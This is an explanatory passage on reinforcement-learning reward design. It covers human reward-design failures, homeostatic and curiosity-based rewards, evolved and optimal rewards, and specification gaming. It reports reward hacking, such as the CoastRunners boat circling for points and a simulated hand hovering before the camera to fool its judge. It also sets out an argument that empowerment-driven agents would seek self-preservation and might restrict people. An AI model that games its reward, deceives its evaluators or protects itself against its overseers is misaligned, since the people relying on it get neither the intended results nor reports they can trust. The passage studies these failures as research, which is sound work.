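One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each number seems reasonable as a judgement of its situation, but the policy with the highest return is to stand at the water and drink for the whole game, which fails the task completely because the agent never eats. Drinking earns up to 0.3 × 200 = 60, while walking to the food risks a long stretch at −1 per step if the agent becomes thirsty on the way.

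Most participants (83%) chose rewards that encoded the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% chose rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to participants treating reward as a rating of how good each situation is. As they worked, 83% described reward this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that situation and failed when the food was far away.

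Almost all participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This is risky because a reward that works with one algorithm may not work with another. Booth and colleagues ran 5,196 reward functions with γ = 0.99 and again with γ = 0.8, and ranked them by how well the agents did the task during training. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Part of the difference between the rankings reflects how quickly agents learned, since the measure covers all of training and not just the final behaviour.

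The study covers one small task, and participants could qualify as experts by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Experienced engineers with more time might do better. But most real tasks have more than four situations to score, and their designers often have no exact measure of success to check against.

### The creature in *Black and White*

Designers can let the user's feedback shape the agent instead of choosing every number in advance. The video game *Black and White* (2001) was an early and ambitious attempt at this. The player is a god who wins over villages with the help of the creature, a giant animal that acts on its own and learns from how the player treats it. According to Game Developer's *Postmortem*, the creature was a gamble for the studio, Lionhead, whose AI programmer, Richard Evans, first had to consider what learning was.

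Wexler's student paper *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2002), which draws on Evans's documentation, describes three parts of the creature's mind. Lists of attributes record what the creature believes about particular objects. Perceptrons, which are simple artificial neurons, represent its desires. Decision trees represent its beliefs about kinds of objects, such as which ones are good to eat.

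A perceptron also computes a weighted sum, multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Here the sum determines how strong a desire is, whereas the household robot's sum determines how much reward an activity earns. A hunger perceptron, for example, might combine low energy with the sight of food. After the creature acts on a desire, it checks how well the action satisfied that desire and adjusts its weights. The player can also stroke the creature after an action to encourage it, or slap it to discourage it.

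Wexler reproduces an example of feedback on nine attacks. The numbers run from strong disapproval at −1 to mild approval at +0.4:

| Town | Defence | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
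| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

From these, the game builds a decision tree for anger, which determines what the creature attacks. Evans, quoted by Wexler, says the algorithm searches for "attributes which best divide the learning episodes into groups with similar feedback values". It adapts ID3, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan's method for building trees that leave as little disorder as possible in each group.

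The tree first separates friendly towns from enemy towns. All four attacks on friendly towns received −1.0, so that group has no disorder, and the creature learns never to attack a friend. Splitting by tribe first would have mixed a −1.0 with milder feedback in every group. Among enemy towns, the best split is by defence. The creature learns to attack weak towns and leave strong ones alone, but the two medium towns received different feedback, +0.2 and 0.0. They differ only in tribe, so the tree splits them by tribe, and the feedback implies that the creature will attack the Greek town and spare the Aztec one.

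The player probably wanted the creature to leave friends alone and attack enemies it can beat. The tree includes the first rule and most of the second, but it also distinguishes between Greeks and Aztecs based on only one attack on each. The player may have no opinion about Aztecs, and may have been too busy to stroke the creature after that attack. The tree also doesn't cover Celtic or Norse towns with medium defences, because the creature has never attacked one.

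The tree also cannot represent a reason that its attributes leave out. If the player disapproved of attacking the strong Norse town because the creature was needed elsewhere, the tree can only link the disapproval to the town's allegiance, defences or tribe. Learning from orders can miss the player's reasons in a similar way. Wexler explains that a creature assumes that any task the player gives it is good, so a player who repeatedly orders attacks on one kind of villager for tactical reasons may later find the creature attacking such villagers unprompted.

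A player's account in PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods* shows the same problem with food. The player slapped their ape for eating the villager who gave tutorials, patted it for eating a pig, and slapped it again for eating another villager. The player meant to teach it that pigs are food and people are not, but the three meals also fit many other rules, such as eating only animals with four legs. Further feedback can rule some of these out. The player came to trust the ape to tend crops and put out fires, although it still relieved itself in the village grain.

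### Needs that can be satisfied

The creature's hunger differs from the robot's goals because eating can satisfy it. The robot earns 0.31 for its thousandth round of fetch, just as it did for the first, because the weighted sum doesn't account for how much it has already played. A real novelty score, though, would fall as fetch became familiar.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out an alternative based on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each need has a set point, its ideal level. The agent's drive *d* measures how far its current internal state *H* is from the set points *h*\*, and its reward is the fall in drive after an action:

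$$d(H) = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2} \qquad\qquad r_{t+1} = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})$$

In its simplest version, the drive is the straight-line distance between the agent's current levels and their set points. Suppose a robot pet needs energy and contact with people, both with a set point of 10. Its energy is 4 and its contact is 8. Eating adds 3 to energy, and play adds 2 to contact. Eating reduces the distance from √(36 + 4) = 6.32 to √(9 + 4) = 3.61, for a reward of 2.72. Play reduces it only to 6, for a reward of 0.32.

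| Energy | Contact | Reward for eating | Reward for play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2.72 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 8 | −1.61 | 2.00 |

The pet eats twice and then plays. Its preference has reversed, with the weights unchanged, because its energy is now full and another meal would move it away from the set point. Play has also become six times as rewarding, even though the pet's need for contact hasn't changed. While the pet was very hungry, hunger made up most of its distance from the set point, so a little more contact barely reduced that distance. Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show this kind of competition between needs.

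The formula for distance therefore implicitly weights the two goals. If the drive were the sum of the two gaps, the hungry pet would get a reward of 3 for eating and 2 for play, and its hunger would not affect the reward for play.

Under this definition, an agent can't earn extra reward by making itself hungry so that it can eat again. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\big[d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})\big] = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(H_{t+1})$$

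The agent can't change its starting distance *d*(*H*₀), so it gets the highest return by keeping its later distances small. Going hungry lowers the agent's reward now, and the meal that follows restores the same amount later, when discounting makes it worth less. The result requires discounting because if γ were exactly 1, the loss and the gain would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to avoid going hungry for a while.

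Homeostatic agents can also act before a need arises. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before it is exposed to cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, which moves its temperature slightly away from the ideal but avoids a larger deviation when the cold arrives.

### Needs against fixed pleasures

A homeostatic agent can still have goals that never run out if its designer adds them to the reward. Berto, Costa and colleagues tested this in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), using the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that behaviour is reinforced when it reduces a drive. Their simulated robot moved around a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. Its battery held up to 50 units, with a set point of 30, and the robot "died" when its charge reached 0.

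Unlike the reward above, this one depended on how far the robot's energy was from the set point, not on the change in that distance. Each step earned 1 point at the set point, minus one point for every unit of energy below it or half a point for every unit above it. In half of the 12 experiments, each station also gave a fixed pleasure value from 1 to 4, regardless of the robot's energy. Berto and colleagues compared robots that used 0.1, 1 or 3 units of energy per step, in one environment where every station charged at the same rate and another where the rates differed.

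When the stations charged equally and gave no pleasure, the slow-burning robot waited near a station and charged when it needed to. With pleasure added, it spent most of its training inside the most pleasant station, and its rewards got worse over time. Staying there can't have been the best policy under its own reward function, because a robot with a full battery loses 10 points per step for being overcharged and gains only 4 from pleasure, while waiting outside at the set point earns 1. The reward function alone did not determine the robot's behaviour, because the algorithm had not found the policy that the function favoured.

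The fast-burning robot largely ignored pleasure and went to the nearest station. The formula gave pleasure the same weight as before, but a robot 25 units below its set point loses 25 points per step, so a difference of 3 points between stations hardly matters. When the stations were equal, each supplied exactly the 3 units per step that this robot used. It could stop its battery from falling but could not raise it, so it could never satisfy a need that the slow robot could satisfy easily.

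When the stations charged at different rates, the slow robot with pleasure found a better compromise. It divided its time between the most pleasant station and a pleasant one that charged slowly, and in most tests it stayed at its set point. Berto and colleagues used only one need and a simple, predictable world, so we can infer little from their results about how a robot would balance several needs.

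Adding up how well an animal's needs are met can hide a dangerous shortage in one of them. In *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals*, Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues (2018) point out that no amount of water makes up for a lack of energy, and running out of either can kill an animal. They therefore measure an artificial animal's wellbeing by its least satisfied need. Suppose one animal has water at 1.0 and energy at 0.1, and another has both at 0.5. An equally weighted sum ranks the first animal higher, with 0.55 against 0.5, although it is close to starving. The minimum ranks the second higher, with 0.5 against 0.1. The straight-line distance falls between the sum and the minimum, since squaring the gaps makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total.

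### Another agent's needs

So far each agent has looked after only its own needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied when a homeostatic agent would help a partner. In their simplest task, only one of two agents had access to food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner, and each agent's energy had a 0.1 probability of dropping from high to low. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

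They compared four versions of the agent with the food. The first responded only to its own drive, and the second could also see its partner's energy level. The third could not see that level, but half of its partner's drive counted as its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Agents in the fourth version could see their partner's energy and also shared its drive. Over 20 runs of each version, only agents whose drive included their partner's learned to keep themselves and their partner alive. Seeing that the partner was hungry made little difference to an agent whose goals didn't depend on its partner's hunger. Agents that shared their partner's drive but couldn't see its energy passed food very often, just in case the partner needed it. Agents that could also see its energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

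The first two versions let their partners starve, even though this ended the episode for both agents. This is probably because a satisfied homeostatic agent expects no net gain from continuing. At the set point, its drive can only rise and later fall again, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. An agent rewarded for every step it was well fed would have had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Satisfiable goals remove the incentive to accumulate reward without limit, but they can also remove an incentive to prolong the episode.

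The result also held when the agent had to carry food across a small grid, and when two mobile agents could each become immobilised and need the other to bring food. In another experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression". It first learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner. In the grid, agents that only used this information survived together for about 350 steps, compared with more than 2,600 for those that also shared the partner's drive. The method relied on both agents expressing their states in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person would not.

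Yoshida and Man built in the main ingredient of this helping behaviour by hand, though they describe the behaviour as emerging. With a weight of 0.5, feeding a hungry partner reduces the agent's drive half as much as feeding itself when hungry. Their finding that perceiving a need did not produce a motive to meet it is more informative.

### Seven values in one household

Hunger and contact cover only a small part of what people would want from a household robot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent called ValuePlanner for a simulated home, with weights on seven broader values. They adapted these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The list includes achievement, hedonism, stewardship (looking after the home) and two kinds of security, one for the body and one for the surroundings. A fixed list of weights, **w**,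 defines a "persona", and the agent tries to maximise the weighted gains Δ**V** over a whole sequence of actions:

$$\Delta V(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{w}^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{V}_t$$

No reward signal trains the agent. A language model receives the persona and proposes subgoals, such as a clean table or a filled cup. A second prompt is used to criticise the plan and request improvements. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions, or reports that the subgoal is impossible. Repeated, similar actions score less, to discourage the agent from cleaning the same table repeatedly, but cleaning a different table still counts in full.

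The weights shaped what the agent did. From the same starting state, a persona that favoured hedonism chose leisure and one that favoured stewardship cleaned. The agent's condition also mattered: an achievement-focused persona slept first if it started out exhausted. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weights on pairs of values in steps of 0.1. Shifting weight from hedonism to stewardship produced a clear trade-off, while stewardship and security of the surroundings rose together because tidying serves both. Similarly, a minute of fetch served both of the household robot's goals better than a minute of tidying.

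Across ten scenarios, ValuePlanner had an average value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other language-model agents, and it used a wider range of actions. But it did not reflect its personas more faithfully. When an evaluator tried to infer the order of an agent's values from its actions, ValuePlanner's agreement score was 0.80, within the other agents' range of 0.75 to 0.81. The amount of deliberation also affected the outcome, as the same system with the same weights gained only 12.4 without the critic.

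A language model judged both the value gains and the inferred personas, which is a weakness when another language model makes the plans. Zhang and colleagues checked its judgements against people's. In one study, 13 participants compared pairs of action sequences, and their choices correlated strongly with the evaluator's scores. In another, people who watched the agent could guess the order of its values better than chance. These checks support the scores as a rough measure of what people see in the agent's behaviour, but they don't test whether the agent should maximise a total. The formula also doesn't penalise time, so a plan that takes several hours can outscore one that achieves nearly as much in ten minutes.

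## What does an agent come to prefer when it generates its own reward?

So far the household robot's reward has depended on its owner or on scores that a designer assigned to each activity. An agent can also compute a reward from its own learning, for example from how badly it predicted what happened. Researchers call this intrinsic reward, and often add it so that an agent will practise things nobody thought to score. A homeostatic agent also computes its own reward, but its set points determine that it will seek food when its energy is low. A reward for learning doesn't single out any object or activity, so the agent's preferences depend on what it has already learned and what its body can do.

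### Error, novelty and progress

A robot can generate its own reward using a model that predicts what its sensors will register after each action. The simplest such reward is the prediction error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings, which leads the robot to seek surprises. Another is learning progress, the rate at which the error falls. Novelty rewards needn't use the error, and are larger for things the robot has done rarely or not for a long time.

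One evening the robot divides its time between three activities. It practises rolling a ball into a basket, and its error falls from 0.9 to 0.5. It drives along the hall, a skill it mastered long ago, with an error of 0.05. It also watches a television tuned to an empty channel, where the static is random and its error stays at 0.9.

| Activity | Error at first | Error at the end | Final reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
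|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling the ball | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Driving along the hall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Watching the snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the robot at first gets as much reward from the ball as from the television. By the end of the evening it gets almost twice as much from the television, and more practice with the ball only widens the gap. The reward from anything the robot can learn disappears as it learns, so it eventually ends up in front of the screen. If the reward is learning progress, the robot gets reward only from the ball. Once it stops improving, that reward ends too, and the robot moves on.

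What a novelty-seeking robot does depends on how novelty is defined, not on the errors. If novelty means the time since the robot last did an activity, the robot will rotate through all three activities, including the drive along the hall. If novelty means an image the robot hasn't seen before, the robot will again prefer the television, because no two screens of snow are alike.

*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) uses the television to illustrate the weakness of error-seeking robots, and predicts that they would stare at it for hours. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) adds the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot doesn't know the wall or its own body precisely enough to predict it. A situation can therefore trap an error-seeking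 robot without being truly random.

The 2007 paper also tests this in a simulation, with a two-wheeled robot and a toy that responds to the pitch of the robot's sounds. At some pitches the toy moves at random, and at others it jumps to the robot. In a third range it stands still, so its distance depends on how the robot drives. A robot that sought learning progress tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and later on making it stand still. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary toy's distance about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. A robot that sought the largest prediction error spent time on uninteresting sounds, and at first learned to predict this distance more slowly than the random robot.

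Learning progress can also go wrong if the robot compares its current error with its error a moment ago, regardless of what it was doing then. Suppose the robot is watching the snow and closes its camera shutter. The picture goes black and the error drops from 0.9 to about 0, a bigger drop than a whole evening with the ball produced, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would be drawn to opening and closing its eyes in front of the television. They propose comparing each error only with earlier errors in similar situations. The error was also about 0 the last time the picture was black, so closing the shutter again counts as no progress.

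### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground Experiment, the researchers tried this reward on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the head, one for the depth of the crouch, and two for the strength and angle of the bash. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. At the start, the robot had no information about which movements affected which sensors, or which toy suited which movement.

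The robot stored every action together with the situation and the result. At first the program treated all these examples as one region. When a region held more than 50 examples, the program split it in two, choosing the split that made the results within each half most alike. To make a prediction, each region recalled its most similar past example. It also kept a list of its own errors *E*, from which the program computed its learning progress:

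$$LP(t) = \bar{E}(t-\tau) - \bar{E}(t)$$

Here *Ē*(*t*) is the average of the region's latest errors, and *Ē*(*t* − τ) is the same average τ predictions earlier. In the 2007 version, each average typically covered about 25 errors and τ was 15. Before each move, the robot sampled some possible actions, found the region each belonged to, and picked the action whose region had recently shown the most progress. In the 2004 version, it typically acted at random one time in five so it could discover progress elsewhere. It considered only the next reward, not the return over many steps.

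The 2004 paper divides a typical run into five phases. The robot began with random movements. It then stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around, usually at places with no toy. Next it bit and bashed a lot, but seldom while facing a toy. In the fourth phase it often looked towards the toys and bit or bashed about half the time, but it did not match the movement to the toy. Finally, it had periods of biting the toy it could bite and bashing the toy it could bash, sometimes 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

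This order probably reflects how soon the robot could make progress in each activity. Looking depends on two numbers, biting on three and bashing on four, so the robot needed fewer examples to get better at predicting the results of looking.

The sequence of behaviors differed from run to run. A real run took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model of the play mat on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the program 200 times in simulation. Only 34% of the simulated runs went through the full sequence from looking, through badly aimed biting and bashing, to well-aimed biting and bashing. But every simulated run included a period of frequent successful bites, and 78% included a period of frequent successful bashes.

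Nobody rewarded the robot for biting, but a choice test like Brown and Young's, given at the right moment, would have shown a clear preference for the toy it could bite. The same test later in the run might have shown the opposite, because it would reflect only the robot's current stage of learning. The robot's more lasting tendency was to do whatever it was getting better at predicting.

The designers still strongly influenced the result. They chose the toys, the movements and the sensors, and a robot can't make progress in predicting something its sensors don't register. They also let the toys come to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to deal with lasting effects of its behaviour.

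The 2007 paper suggests combining learning progress with other rewards in a weighted sum. The learning-progress term would help the household robot while it was still learning to tidy. Once the robot had mastered tidying, the term would add nothing to the reward for tidying, and a new toy could draw the robot away unless the owner's reward outweighed the reward for learning about the toy.

### Rewards that evolve

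Engineers wrote the AIBO's reward by hand, but animals explore without anyone designing a reward for exploration. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window.

Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a motive to explore because exploring helped animals survive and reproduce. If exploration were instead a conditioned reinforcer, animals would have to learn to value it because it led to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this link. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a bell that once signaled food loses value each time it rings without any.

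Ackley and Littman (1991) let a population of simulated agents evolve its own goals. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation. During its life, the agent adjusted the action network to reach situations that the evaluation network scored highly, while the evaluation network stayed fixed. No designer scored the agents' behaviour, but an agent that inherited a high score for dangerous situations would learn to seek them out, and was more likely to die before passing on its networks. The population did well for a time but eventually died out, so inherited goals that have worked so far may later fail.

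In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) also simulate evolving agents. They argue that an animal's built-in way of evaluating its actions, such as pain after an injury, has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but it has given them rewards for eating, playing and exploring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that a designer may have good reason to do something similar. They separate the reward *r*, from which the agent learns, from fitness *F*, the measure by which the designer judges its whole life. An agent *A* with reward *r* lives in an environment *E* drawn from some range of possibilities, and produces a history *h*. The optimal reward gives the highest fitness on average:

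$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E \rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

One candidate for *r* is fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding the agent directly for success. It can do better only when the agent is limited by too little time, incomplete information or a poor learning method.

Their first experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid and a task much like the food-and-water game that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. The agent's fitness is the number of steps it spends without hunger, so drinking helps only because a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

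| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gained 0.04 per step by not being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in a hungry agent, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough. The best function also gave a small penalty for being hungry but not thirsty, so standing at the water wasn't worthwhile. In Booth and colleagues' study, the participant whose reward favoured drinking for the whole game set the difference between being thirsty and not thirsty, for a hungry agent, at 1.3.

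The second experiment produced behaviour that looks like play. The grid contained two boxes, and the agent had to open one and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was opening and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they already knew how when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn after the food appeared that opening a box led to it.

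In the later paper, Singh and colleagues gave the agent a more serious handicap. It searched for worms in a 3-by-3 grid with a dead-end corridor in each row. A worm was hidden at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at random in one of the other two corridors. The agent planned with a learned model built on the false assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had just checked.

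Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a form of novelty:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The value of φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty term is 0 for an action the agent repeats immediately, 0.5 for one it last took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

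| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating typically got stuck after about one worm, because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. Acting at random worked better because it kept the agent moving. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and with it the agent checked the corridors systematically for its whole life. The agent still needed some reward for eating, or it would have eaten only as part of its exploration.

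The "shaping" rewards that engineers often use to speed up learning would not have fixed this. In the strict sense, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the fitness-based agent was already following a bad policy that was best according to its faulty model. Rewarding learning progress probably wouldn't have helped for long either. The next worm's position was partly random, so the agent's predictions would soon have stopped improving, and it would no longer have been rewarded for checking the corridors. The worm-eater had to keep searching even when it had nothing left to learn, whereas the AIBO needed to move on at that point.

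These experiments show that rewarding success directly can be a poor way to get it from a limited agent, but not that a designer could easily find a better reward for a household robot. Singh and colleagues ran thousands of simulated lives in tiny worlds, and they included the novelty term because they expected systematic exploration to help. Their search could find the best weight for that term, but it couldn't have discovered a motive they had left out.

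### Agents that set their own goals

Singh and colleagues chose a rule for calculating reward before each agent's life began and kept it fixed. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, instead lets the reward function change as the agents learn. An earlier version (2024) explains that survival can serve as an implicit measure of success, since only agents that behave well enough survive. The agents turn this measure into frequent rewards for particular kinds of behaviour and revise those rewards as conditions change. In the simulations, populations adjusted to new challenges as their rewards changed.

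So agents can usefully revise their own rewards when their survival is at stake. This is much weaker evidence of what they would choose in a comfortable house, where a robot would keep running whether it preferred fetch or tidying.

Some recent agents choose specific goals but not the standard they use to choose them. ValuePlanner (Zhang et al., 2026) proposed its own subgoals, but these followed the weights in its persona. This is evidence that such an agent can find activities that fit the values its designers specify, but not that it would arrive at those values by itself.

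Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue for a more general standard, in which agents can suffer permanent damage or die and try to stay alive by maximising empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence the range of its possible futures. The household robot has more empowerment in the hall with the doors open than locked in a cupboard, and none if it breaks down for good. Such an agent would therefore be driven to preserve itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it could also come to care for others, because cooperation often gives everyone more options in the long run.

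This argument is theoretical, and Yoshida and Man's experiments give some reason for caution, since agents that didn't share their partner's drive let the partner starve. Those agents weren't maximising empowerment, so the experiments don't test the proposal directly, but they show that an agent won't always help a partner it depends on. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can sometimes gain options in the short term by restricting others. A robot could give itself more room by keeping the family out of the hall, and would have reason to let them in only if it valued what they could do for it later.

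## What does an agent learn from a flawed reward?

A robot's reward often leaves out part of what its designer wants, which is why the household robot could earn its button presses by hiding toys under the sofa. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is named after behaviour that meets the objective as written but doesn't bring about the intended outcome, which many papers call reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to raise that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

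OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

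In both cases the learning algorithm worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can make the outcome worse, because a weaker one might never find the shortcut. A reward that has produced good behaviour so far may therefore stop doing so when engineers improve the training.

### Paying for progress

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task may rarely get that far, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, as nearly all of Booth and colleagues' participants did. This is called shaping, and it can easily change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

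Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on shaping, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions that ends at a goal worth 100. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 whenever it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can always earn more by delaying its arrival.

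The remedy is to charge for steps away from the goal as much as the agent earns for steps towards it. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might measure how close a toy is to the toy box. The added reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the robot carries the toy from A to B to C and back to A. With γ = 1, the added rewards cancel out:

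$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

When γ is less than 1, the discounted total over *T* steps is γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀), because the potentials in between cancel. The first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so in the long run every policy's return falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), and their ranking doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent given a potential-based reward learns exactly as it would if the potential were instead included in its initial estimates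 of each action's value.

The guarantee covers only the added reward. If the owner presses the button whenever the floor looks clear from the sofa, a well-designed potential will help the robot learn more quickly to hide toys.

### When is a proxy safe?

A reward that stands in for what the designer really wants is called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when improving an agent's score on a proxy can never make its true performance worse. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of policy π. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the wrong order:

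$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Because it leaves out only one room, a plan with a higher score never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

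This works only because the robot in the example either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose instead that one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on half of them. The reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom averages 0.6 a day for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, but the owner gets an average of 0.6 clean rooms a day from the first and 1.5 from the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist.

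The definition is so strict that one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either policy. The theorem therefore implies that almost any proxy could mislead an agent, but not that it will. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents trained on hand-made proxies, in which reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. To predict a particular proxy's effect, we need to know the agent's initial behaviour and how the proxy scores it.

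### Rewards from camera images

A simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so it can easily check whether the robot has opened the right one. A real robot often has only camera images. Engineers increasingly use a reward model, a trained network that scores an attempt based on images of it and a written instruction. They then don't have to write a formula, but an agent can exploit the model's mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

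In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious failure. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the arm did not do this but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The arm's policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and pulled the wrong drawer further out in 14.1%.

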